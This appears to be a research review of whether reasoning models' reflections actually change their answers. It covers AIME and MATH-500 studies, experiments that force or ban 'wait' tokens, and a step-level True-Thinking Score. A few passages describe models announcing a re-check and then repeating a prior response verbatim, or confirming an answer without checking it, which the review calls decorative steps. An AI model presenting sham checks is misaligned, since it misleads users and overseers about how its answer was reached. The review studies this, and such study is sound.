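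| Model | AIME 2024, first | AIME 2024, final | MATH-500, first | MATH-500, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 72.5 | 72.5 | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 | 52.1 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 53.3 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 82.1 | 92.2 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 | 78.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 |
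| Magistral-Small-2506 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 98.4 |

On AIME 2024, accuracy hardly changed after the first candidate answer. On MATH-500, the net gain in correct answers equaled 29% to 67% of the number of wrong first answers. The two years of AIME problems made up 56% of all traces because the team sampled each AIME problem 32 times and each MATH-500 problem once. The pooled share of corrective reflections therefore depends heavily on the problems where reflection helped least.

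Kang and colleagues found that most models produced more candidate answers on easier problems, and concluded that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Magistral, for example, wrote 9.3 candidates per trace on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024. But the accuracy figures suggest that reflection may be more useful on easier problems. A wrong answer to an easy problem is probably often a slip that the model can catch by checking again, while a wrong answer to an AIME problem may come from a method the model can't improve on.

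However, extraction errors may explain part of the MATH-500 gains. If the extractor labels an intermediate figure as an answer, the verifier marks it wrong, and the real answer that follows looks like a correction. Annotators rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had only about 24 wrong first answers on that set, so extraction errors could account for a good part of them.

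### Corrections before the first answer

A model has usually made other attempts at parts of a problem before it writes its first candidate answer. On AIME 2024, MiMo-7B-RL wrote an average of 11,728 tokens before its first candidate and 2,320 after it. If the model caught an algebra slip at token 3,000 and went on to reach the right answer, Kang and colleagues would count its first candidate as correct. Their figures cover only reflection that follows a candidate answer, and most of the trace comes before that point.

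To study reflection throughout the trace, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, split the traces of four models into steps and had GPT-5 label each one. In the reasoning models, about a third of all steps, and sometimes more, were reflective. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of the reflective steps were "rechecks", in which the model verifies an intermediate result, and most of the others were "rethinks", in which it changes its approach. GPT-5 labeled about 85% to 95% of the rechecks as confirming the earlier result.

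Rechecks in the middle of a trace also mostly confirm earlier work, but 5% to 15% of them correct an error, which is well above 2%. A trace with fifty rechecks would contain roughly three to eight corrected errors, any of which might have made the answer wrong. These figures also leave out rethinks, which are closer to what DeepSeek presented as an aha moment. But GPT-5's labels describe only what the text appears to do, and the reasoning model might have recovered from some of those errors without the recheck.

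### Training on more reflection

If reflections rarely change answers, it is odd that models trained on traces full of them do better. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces with different amounts of reflection. They started with correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six datasets by cutting the traces at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each trace then added a final response so that the text didn't break off. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one cut at the sixth candidate, which had longer traces, covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the one cut at the first.

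The models trained on more reflection did better despite having half as many problems to train on. With traces from Qwen3-8B, cutting at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised average accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers added 2.65 points and reflection added 1.15.

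Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with several rounds of reflection shows the model several ways to solve the same problem. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations. The models also had little chance to learn to correct mistakes from these datasets, because every cut trace had to lead to the right answer, including those cut at the first candidate. Nearly all the reflections in the longer versions must therefore have confirmed an answer that was already right.

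A second experiment addresses this objection. For each of about 6,000 problems, the team collected one Qwen3-8B trace that contained a correction and one that contained only confirmations. They then built five training datasets in which corrective traces made up between 0% and 100% of the examples. Imitating corrections evidently didn't teach the models to correct themselves. The chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points within each model, with no trend.

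Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to correct wrong answers through later reflection. The training may still have improved the checks that come before the first answer, since better checks there would also improve first answers.

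### Rebus puzzles and revisions that don't stick

Mathematics problems may be poorly suited to studying sudden realisations. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead used rebus puzzles, which hide a word or phrase in an arrangement of letters and pictures. Solving one often requires dropping the obvious reading. A small pilot found 63 substantial changes of mind in 120 rebus traces, 38 in 119 AIME traces, and 3 in 120 MATH-500 traces.

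The main test used 300 Chinese and 100 English puzzles and eleven recent models, whose accuracy ranged from 14.2% to 57.2%. The AhaPro team wanted to record improvements that stop short of a new answer, so they described the state of the reasoning at each point in three parts: the candidate answers, the evidence the model is using, and whether that evidence supports or contradicts the candidates. The quality of a state is the average of three scores,

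$$Q=\frac{q_A+q_E+q_V}{3},$$

where $q_A$ is 1 if the preferred answer is right and 0 otherwise, $q_E$ measures how much of the required evidence the model has found, and $q_V$ measures how well the evidence fits the answer.

In one English puzzle, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first tried "man-in-the-moon", which scores 0.33. Then it wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully", read the picture as M-A-in-E, and got "Maine", which scores 1. In the next step it wrote "Let us reconsider" and reached Maine again in the same way. The annotation counts the first passage as a successful aha moment but the second only as a candidate, because the second did not change the state.

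The AhaPro team calls an aha moment "functional" if it improves the state of the reasoning and the model keeps the improvement. This label is a judgement about the text and doesn't establish that the passage caused the final answer. The counts for all eleven models add up to 19,165 passages that looked like reconsideration. Of these, about a third involved a substantial revision, and 2,413 (13%) were functional.

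Models also failed to adopt some of the better states they found. The share they did not adopt ranged from 7.7% for GPT-5.5, which is only 3 cases out of 39, to 60.2% for ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro. In 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces where a model explicitly detected a conflict, no effective revision followed.

The team compared the first answer each model preferred with its final one. Depending on the model, reflection corrected 3.1% to 22.8% of initially wrong answers and made 0% to 11.1% of initially right answers wrong. Across all eleven models, 115 answers changed from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong.

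These rates come from only 2,304 of the 4,400 attempts, because many traces had no identifiable first preference or no final answer. The included attempts can be very unrepresentative. Doubao was right in 86.4% of its included attempts but only 41.2% of all its attempts, and its correction rate of 15.8% is based on 3 answers out of 19. The highest rate, 22.8% for Qwen 3.8 Max, is based on a larger sample, with 23 corrections out of 101.

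GPT-5.6 Sol's traces averaged 105 characters per puzzle and GPT-5.5's averaged 154, while Kimi K3's averaged over 19,000. The team ran both GPT models with reasoning effort set to "none" and Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking switched off, so for these three models it analysed only a short explanation that the prompt asked for along with the answer. Their results are weak evidence of how they reflect when they reason at length.

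Language models also did most of the labelling. On 50 traces, Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5, both among the eleven models under test, agreed in 87% to 94% of cases on whether a trace contained a given kind of event, but less well on individual events (an F1 score of 76.7%, where 100% is perfect agreement). In a set of 110 traces, humans had confirmed 62 effective revisions. The full scheme found 49 of them, with 11 false alarms. Searching for reflective phrases found 48, but with 37 false alarms, so counts of words like "wait" will overstate how often a model revises anything.

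### Removing the earlier reasoning

In one experiment, the AhaPro team intervened by restarting models from points where they had settled on an answer and then identified a conflict. The model either kept all its earlier reasoning or got only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict. The settled answer was wrong at 60 of these points and right at 22 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and wrong at 44 and right at 31 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

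Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 34 of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning in place, and in 15 with that reasoning removed. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the number fell from 21 of 44 to 4. But the models mostly switched to other wrong answers. The number of corrected answers rose only from 6 to 11 for Plus and from 5 to 7 for Max, which could easily be chance. Where the original answer had been right, removing the reasoning increased errors from 1 to 4 of 22 for Plus and from 4 to 9 of 31 for Max.

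This is fair evidence that the text a model has already written makes it more likely to keep its answer, whether the answer is good or bad. That may help explain why so many reflections confirm the earlier answer. But the two conditions also differ in the length and content of the prompt, so the experiment can't identify which part of the earlier text had the effect.

The team also let the models make three independent attempts and choose among them. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer in at least one attempt for 16 of the 60 wrong cases, but picked it in only 10. Often the model had already misread the picture, and reconsidering doesn't help in that case. When the team added a written description of the picture, three models' accuracy on 100 puzzles rose by 10 to 16 points.

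### Reflections that spoil a right answer

Qwen Pilot (2026), a research team at Alibaba, named the reverse of the aha moment an "oops moment", in which the model reaches a right answer and then starts a redundant reflection that changes it to a wrong one. The team noticed these while training the base model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone, much as DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. In one example, the model reached the right answer, 3507, wrote "Wait, let me double check...", added conditions that weren't in the problem, and finished with 15.

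*FIPO* (Yang, 2026), a slide talk from the same team, reports aha moments in about 1% of all traces and oops moments in nearly 3%. The labels came from majority votes by gpt-oss-120b, and a second model verified the answers.

In Yang's slides, reflection changed right answers to wrong ones three times as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones. This ratio depends on how often the model was right before it reflected, because a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to correct. The slides give both rates as shares of all traces, so they can't be used to work out how often reflection changed an answer that was right, or corrected one that was wrong.

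The other transition counts also show the opposite pattern. Corrections outnumbered spoiled answers by more than three to one in AhaPro, and all eight of Kang and colleagues' models were more accurate on average in their final answers than in their first candidates. DeepSeek-R1-0528's first candidate was right 89% of the time and its accuracy still rose, so it must have corrected wrong answers at more than eight times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. The predominance of oops moments may be specific to Qwen Pilot's training run, or to a model that is still learning when to check, so it is weak evidence about finished reasoning models.

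*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of the harm. The researchers cut the trace after every step and forced the model to answer, instead of waiting for it to write an answer down. On a science test and AIME 2025, the models Qwen3 and InternS1 were right at some point but wrong at the end in 20% to 33% of cases. Qwen3 would have scored 91.7% instead of 58.3% on AIME 2025 if someone who knew the solutions had stopped it at its first right answer.

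This method gives the model many chances to be right. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged over 370 steps, and one lucky guess among hundreds of forced answers counts as having reached the solution. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but in their tests on problems with images, the harm was greater on open questions (24% of solved cases, against 11% for multiple-choice). That is a reasonable argument against pure chance, but the model hadn't settled on an answer that appears once when forced and is gone at the next step, so these figures are better read as an upper limit.

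Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, count only answers that the model wrote of its own accord. They define "answer drift" as occurring when a trace contains a right candidate but ends wrong. Even this measure can mislead, because a trace that runs out of tokens also counts as ending wrong. In both examples they analyse, the untrained model found the right answer, kept trying alternatives, and hit the token limit without giving a final answer, so it failed to stop rather than settling on a wrong answer.

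Lee and colleagues also used the transitions for training. Ordinary GRPO applies the same penalty throughout a trace that reaches the right answer and then changes to a wrong one. Their method splits the trace at its candidate answers, rewarding segments that lead to a right answer and penalising those that lead to a wrong one. Adding it to Liu and colleagues' length-corrected version of GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%. The model used phrases that signal a change of approach 41% less often, while the length of its traces hardly changed. The gain is small and uneven (on AIME 2025 the score fell from 50.3% to 47.5%), but it suggests that a model can learn to leave out some reflections without losing accuracy.

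### Checks that change nothing

A confirmatory reflection isn't necessarily a wasted one. Nobody can know beforehand which check will find an error, so the value of checking has to be averaged over all the checks, including those that find nothing. If an answer is wrong with probability $p$, and reflection corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$, then reflecting changes expected accuracy by

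$$pc-(1-p)s.$$

In the pooled AhaPro results, $c$ is about 7.4% and $s$ about 4.4%. At those rates, reflection raises accuracy only if the model's first answer is wrong more than about 38% of the time. The AhaPro models' first answers were wrong in 68% of the cases compared, so reflection made them more accurate overall. A model that was right 80% of the time and reflected no better would lose about two percentage points. These estimates are rough because they pool eleven quite different models, but they show that reflection can help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

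When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5-point gain from reflection that they had calculated from their transition counts. The tokens after the first answer therefore improved accuracy, although most of the individual reflections in them did not change the answer.

A check can also be useful by making an answer more certain. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a check catches half of its errors and never rejects a right answer. An answer that passes then has about an 89% chance of being right. The answer hasn't changed, but the model has a better reason to stop and commit to it. If the check raises the probability that the model gives that answer, it is a functional step, even though a count of transitions would list it as right to right.

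All of this assumes that the check could have failed. A model that has written 38 might redo the sum and accept the result, or it might write "yes, 38 is correct" regardless of what the sum would give. When 38 is the right answer, the two traces can look identical. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by inserting a wrong number before the check to see whether the model corrects it.

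## Forcing a model to reconsider, or preventing it

Experimenters can force a model to reconsider, or prevent it from doing so, and compare how many problems it solves in each case. Because the experimenter decides when the model reflects, the comparison isn't distorted by models' tendency to reflect more when they are failing. If accuracy drops when a model can't reflect, at least some of its reflections were functional, but the experiment doesn't identify which ones because it tests reflection as a whole.

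### Asking for a second look

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had chat models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again using the review. After two rounds, all four models did worse on grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. Other researchers had reported gains, but they had used the known solution to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the process was stopped this way, but fell to 74.7% when it wasn't.

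Huang and colleagues also argued that a method that uses several responses should be compared with other methods that use the same number. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

Newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without outside feedback. On logic puzzles and word games, the model answered and then revised its answer. On harder reasoning questions, it also wrote a critique before revising. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, in percent. In SAT puzzles, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of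 expert-level questions, here all multiple-choice.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
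| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The gains are most convincing on SAT, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Mistral corrected about half of its wrong answers and got about 6% of its right ones wrong after reconsidering. Across the BBEH tasks, gains were also larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65, with language models judging how easy each task was to check).

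The HLE gains are much weaker evidence of self-correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers there and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose because 89% of its first answers were wrong, so it corrected more answers than it spoiled. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues compared one response with two or three, so their results don't meet the standard that Huang and colleagues set. Using the extra responses for independent attempts might have produced some of the same gain. Still, current models often repair an answer that they can check step by step, so "models cannot self-correct" is no longer a fair summary.

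### Planting an error

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the error was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the claim when the user made it, but ended its turn without a correction when the claim was in its own reply.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

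$$1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on errors ranging from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty multi-step solutions. These models could evidently have corrected many of the errors they left in their own replies. This fits the AhaPro finding that models kept more wrong answers when their earlier reasoning was still in the context.

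Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached without the cue. Qwen3-32B rose from 4.5% to 79.3% with its reasoning mode off, compared with 89.4% with it on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so their checks are not always a formality and, at least with planted errors, often detect mistakes in the earlier text.

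Training data may explain the difference. Tsui examined four ordinary instruction datasets and found that the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on just 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though most of the test problems were about mathematics and over 98% of the traces were not.

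These results probably overstate how much "Wait" helps in ordinary use. Every reply in the benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" can fix an answer but can't make a correct one wrong. When Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. And because a model often stops after stating an answer, "Wait" both signals doubt and keeps the model writing. "But" and "However" also have both effects, though they worked less well.

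### Extra tokens without the cue

Experimenters can add the cue inside a reasoning model's trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the resulting model was about to end its trace, they blocked the end marker and added "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, but the test has only 30 problems, so this means 17 right answers instead of 15. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

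As with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's forced second pass, the gain could come from the extra tokens rather than the cue. Muennighoff and colleagues partly separated the two in another experiment in the same paper, where they blocked the end marker twice and added either "Wait" or nothing. On MATH-500, the model scored 93.0% when it stopped normally, 90.2% when it had to continue without a cue, and 93.0% when it continued after "Wait". The corresponding scores were 57.6%, 55.1% and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 50.0%, 50.0% and 53.3% on AIME.

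The cue therefore had an effect that continuing alone did not, but it mostly offset the harm of forcing the model to continue. With two uses of "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem and answered four more science questions correctly than when it stopped normally, but it did no better on MATH-500. The word's meaning may not matter much, since "Hmm" did equally well on the two larger tests.

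Even this control doesn't quite equalize tokens, because it fixes how many times the model continues but not how much it writes. A fair test would stop the model at the same point in both conditions, add the cue in only one, and allow the same number of further tokens in each. A third condition could use those tokens for a fresh attempt, to show whether rereading the old work is better than starting over. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a design that holds traces at exact lengths from 256 to 16,384 tokens, but it reaches those lengths by adding "Wait" repeatedly, so longer traces also get more cues.

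Forcing a model to reconsider also seems to help less than the first *s1* result suggested. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, reports that the *s1* model's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. Wu also tested four other models on AIME 2024. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 77.8% with no "Wait", with one and with two, and it kept its previous answer about 98% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 improved only from 28.3% to 30.0%. After the second "Wait", it repeated its previous response word for word in 86.7% of cases, sometimes after an opening such as "Let's re-check this". Announcing a re-check and then repeating the same response is a clear example of a decorative step.

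Other tests had similar results. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forcing a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to continue reasoning left its accuracy largely unchanged, and that doing the same with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could lower its accuracy. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that forcing the newer Qwen3.5-4B to continue, with a budget of about 64,000 tokens, added roughly 2,600 tokens per response. Accuracy had already levelled off at 16,000 tokens in mathematics and science, and at 32,000 in coding.

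None of this shows that a reasoning model's own reflections are useless, because forcing adds reflections only where the model would otherwise have stopped, after any checks it made on its own. To test those earlier checks, researchers have to remove them.

### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tried to prevent reconsideration by making words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify" almost impossible to generate, so the model had to choose other tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the ban, followed by the change in length. AMC 2023 is an easier contest than AIME.

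| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

Traces became 13% to 31% shorter with no consistent loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that these models can do without many of the tokens they write. But the ban did more harm on problems with images. On one test, it shortened the traces of one model, Kimi-VL, by 60% and lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%.

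Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit self-reflection isn't essential to advanced reasoning. That is true of the vocabulary of reflection, but some checking continued without it. In one example, Qwen3-32B normally worked through essentially the same algebra five times. With the vocabulary banned, it stopped repeating the algebra but still rejected a false root and tested its solution in both original equations, without announcing either check. The result therefore can't show how the model would do with no checking at all.

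The ban affects more than reflection, because the list includes everyday words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". It could also raise accuracy just by helping more traces finish, since a trace that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens counted as wrong. The gains in the table are therefore weak evidence that the missing reflections were harmful.

Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, depended on the words much more. These models had learned by imitating a larger one. Without the words, their accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. On the easier AMC problems, they lost only slightly more than Qwen3-32B, which had gone through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, but model size could explain it equally well.

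*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), by contrast, penalised eight such words in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1. This saved about 1,000 tokens per response, with minimal loss in performance at each of five difficulty levels. A small model that learned by imitation therefore doesn't necessarily need these words. The paper also reports that inserting a single "wait" made the word about a hundred times more likely at later positions, so reflections can multiply without any new reason for doubt.

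### What an average can hide

If reflection corrects a model's answers to some hard problems but spoils its answers to some easy ones, preventing it could leave average accuracy unchanged even though many individual answers depend on it. Testing for this requires removing reflections selectively and breaking down the results by difficulty.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to suppress only the reflections that confirm what the model has just written. They noticed that models start these reflections with less confidence than others, often giving "Wait" a fairly low probability when they could just as easily move on. So the team blocked "wait" only where its probability was below a threshold. With the threshold they preferred for each model, traces became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and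 average accuracy on four mathematics tests changed by at most 0.7 points.

These thresholds differ between models, and the team picked them after seeing the results. Using the strictest threshold, 0.9, for every model gives a more even comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the block on the hard AIME problems, MATH-500 and the easy GSM8K. It also shows the change in average length over all four tests.

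| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 → 28.3 | 82.7 → 81.6 | 75.7 → 75.2 | −18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.8 → 47.1 | 92.6 → 93.6 | 92.1 → 92.2 | −17.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4 → 66.3 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 93.6 → 94.2 | −12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.3 → 76.7 | 95.4 → 94.4 | 96.5 → 96.4 | −9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4 → 78.8 | 96.4 → 95.6 | 96.3 → 96.1 | −8.4% |

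With reflection blocked, all five models lost accuracy on AIME, by 2.9 points on average, but almost none on the two easier tests. Each model's AIME result comes from only 30 problems, attempted eight times each, so no single loss is convincing, but it is more persuasive that all five models lost accuracy. The easier tests give no evidence that blocking reflection raises accuracy.

This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection after the first candidate answer hardly changed accuracy on AIME. But blocking "wait" affects the whole trace, and on AIME most of the trace comes before the first candidate. On hard problems, the reflections that matter may be those that help the model reach an answer at all. The high threshold also catches more than confirmations, since many confident uses of "wait" fall below 0.9.

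Choosing steps by their content instead of by a single word may avoid the loss. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the steps of correct traces, then rewarded Qwen3-8B for traces with fewer redundant, backtracking or mistaken steps. In one of two training runs, this stage reduced the average response from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens, while accuracy went from 65.0% to 65.8% on AIME 2024 and from 56.7% to 56.3% on AIME 2025. But the stage also trained the model further, so the result doesn't show that the original steps were decorative.

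### Checks that a first impression sets off

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a quick guess when it reads the question and keeps checking when its reasoning leads to a different answer. This could explain checks that aren't responses to errors. To measure the guess, they made the model answer 64 times without reasoning. They split the questions into two halves by how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning. Across three models and three sets of questions, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. Within a task, the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whatever the gap, which suggests that the longer traces weren't just due to harder questions.

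To test for a causal effect, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had reached an answer in its trace, leaving the model with only its own reasoning. The text after the first answer became 31% to 54% shorter. Accuracy fell slightly on letter-counting questions (from 93.8% to 93.2% in English and from 73.4% to 72.9% in Chinese). It rose from 27.2% to 29.3% on logic questions, from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 (a gain of one problem) and from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025 (a gain of three). The researchers attribute the improvements largely to traces no longer getting stuck in loops.

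Deleting the question removes the model's first impression, but it also prevents the model from rereading the problem to check whether it misread it. The model might then stop sooner simply because it has less to verify. A second experiment kept the question and changed the model's initial guess. The team trained the model on statements of the right or wrong answer to particular letter-counting questions and compared it with models trained on statements about other questions. Training on a wrong answer lengthened the average trace from 356 to 455 tokens, and training on the right one shortened it from 601 to 412.

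This is good evidence that a guess can trigger or prevent reflection, though only for one model on very simple questions. If the same happens on harder questions, a "Wait" there is weak evidence that the working is wrong. On AIME 2024, the most common guess was right at most 3.3% of the time, so even a correct solution would nearly always contradict that guess.

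## Altering a step's numbers: the True-Thinking Score

Forcing or banning reflection affects a whole trace at once. Finding out whether one particular check affects the answer requires altering only that check. Zhao and colleagues do this for every step in turn. Their True-Thinking Score (TTS) measures how much the probability of a model's answer changes when they alter the numbers in a single step. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, mainly tested three small reasoning models, and a revised 2026 version adds much larger ones.

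### Four probabilities for each step

Zhao and colleagues start with a finished trace and divide it into sentences. They give the model the question and the whole trace, add the cue "The final result is", and record its answer. This is the reference answer, and the score is based on its probability, whether or not it is correct.

To score a step, the researchers cut the trace immediately after it, so the model has only the question, the earlier steps (the context) and the step itself. They use the same cue to make the model answer at once. They measure the probability of the reference answer four times, once for each combination of intact or altered context and intact or altered step.

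The team alters text by adding small random offsets, between −3 and 3 but never 0, to its numbers. The wording and length stay nearly the same, so any change in probability should come from the numbers. If the step being scored contains no numbers, the team deletes it, but in the context they change only the numbers.

Let $C$ and $s$ be the original context and step, $C'$ and $s'$ their altered versions, and $y^*$ the reference answer. The score is

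$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big).$$

The first difference is the step's necessity effect, and the second is its sufficiency effect.

In a plain-language account of the first version, Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain why the score needs both tests. A necessity test finds steps that work together with their context, such as a list of cases that must all be counted to get the total. But it can miss a check that repeats a result already in the context, like the second calculation of 37 × 24 in the earlier example.

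Because it uses absolute values, the score measures a step's influence in either direction. A step that contains a mistake may make the reference answer less likely, which gives a negative difference, but the model has still used the step. Without the absolute values, a step with effects of +0.3 and −0.3 would average out to zero and look decorative. However, ignoring the sign means the score can't distinguish a helpful step from a harmful one.

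Random offsets don't always change a step's result. *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a replication of the method by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example from a real trace. The model had written (33 + 19 + 14) − (6 + 4 + 2) + 0, which equals 54. The altered version, (30 + 16 + 17) − (5 + 2 + 0) + −2, also equals 54. A model that worked out the altered sum would get the same result as before, and the step would look unnecessary. In a sum of seven numbers, random offsets cancel out about 7% of the time, so such coincidences can explain only a small part of the low scores.

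### Two invented examples

Suppose a model has worked out an area and then checks it by a second method. These invented figures are the probabilities of its reference answer immediately after the check:

| | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Context intact | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Context altered | 0.62 | 0.12 |

Altering the check lowers the probability by only 0.01 when the context is intact, so the check would seem to do almost nothing if we tested only for necessity. When the context is altered, the intact check raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.62, an effect of 0.50. The score is (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255. If the sufficiency effect had been zero, the score would have been 0.005, and Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or lower.

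Suppose another check has a necessity effect of 0.002 and a sufficiency effect of 0.004. Its score is 0.003, so it counts as decorative. The model's answer hardly depends on the numbers in this check, whether the earlier working is right or wrong.

### How many steps score near zero

On the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally wrote a smaller share of decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6 had a higher share than the Nemotron model despite being several times as large. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, perhaps partly because calculation makes up much of a mathematics trace.

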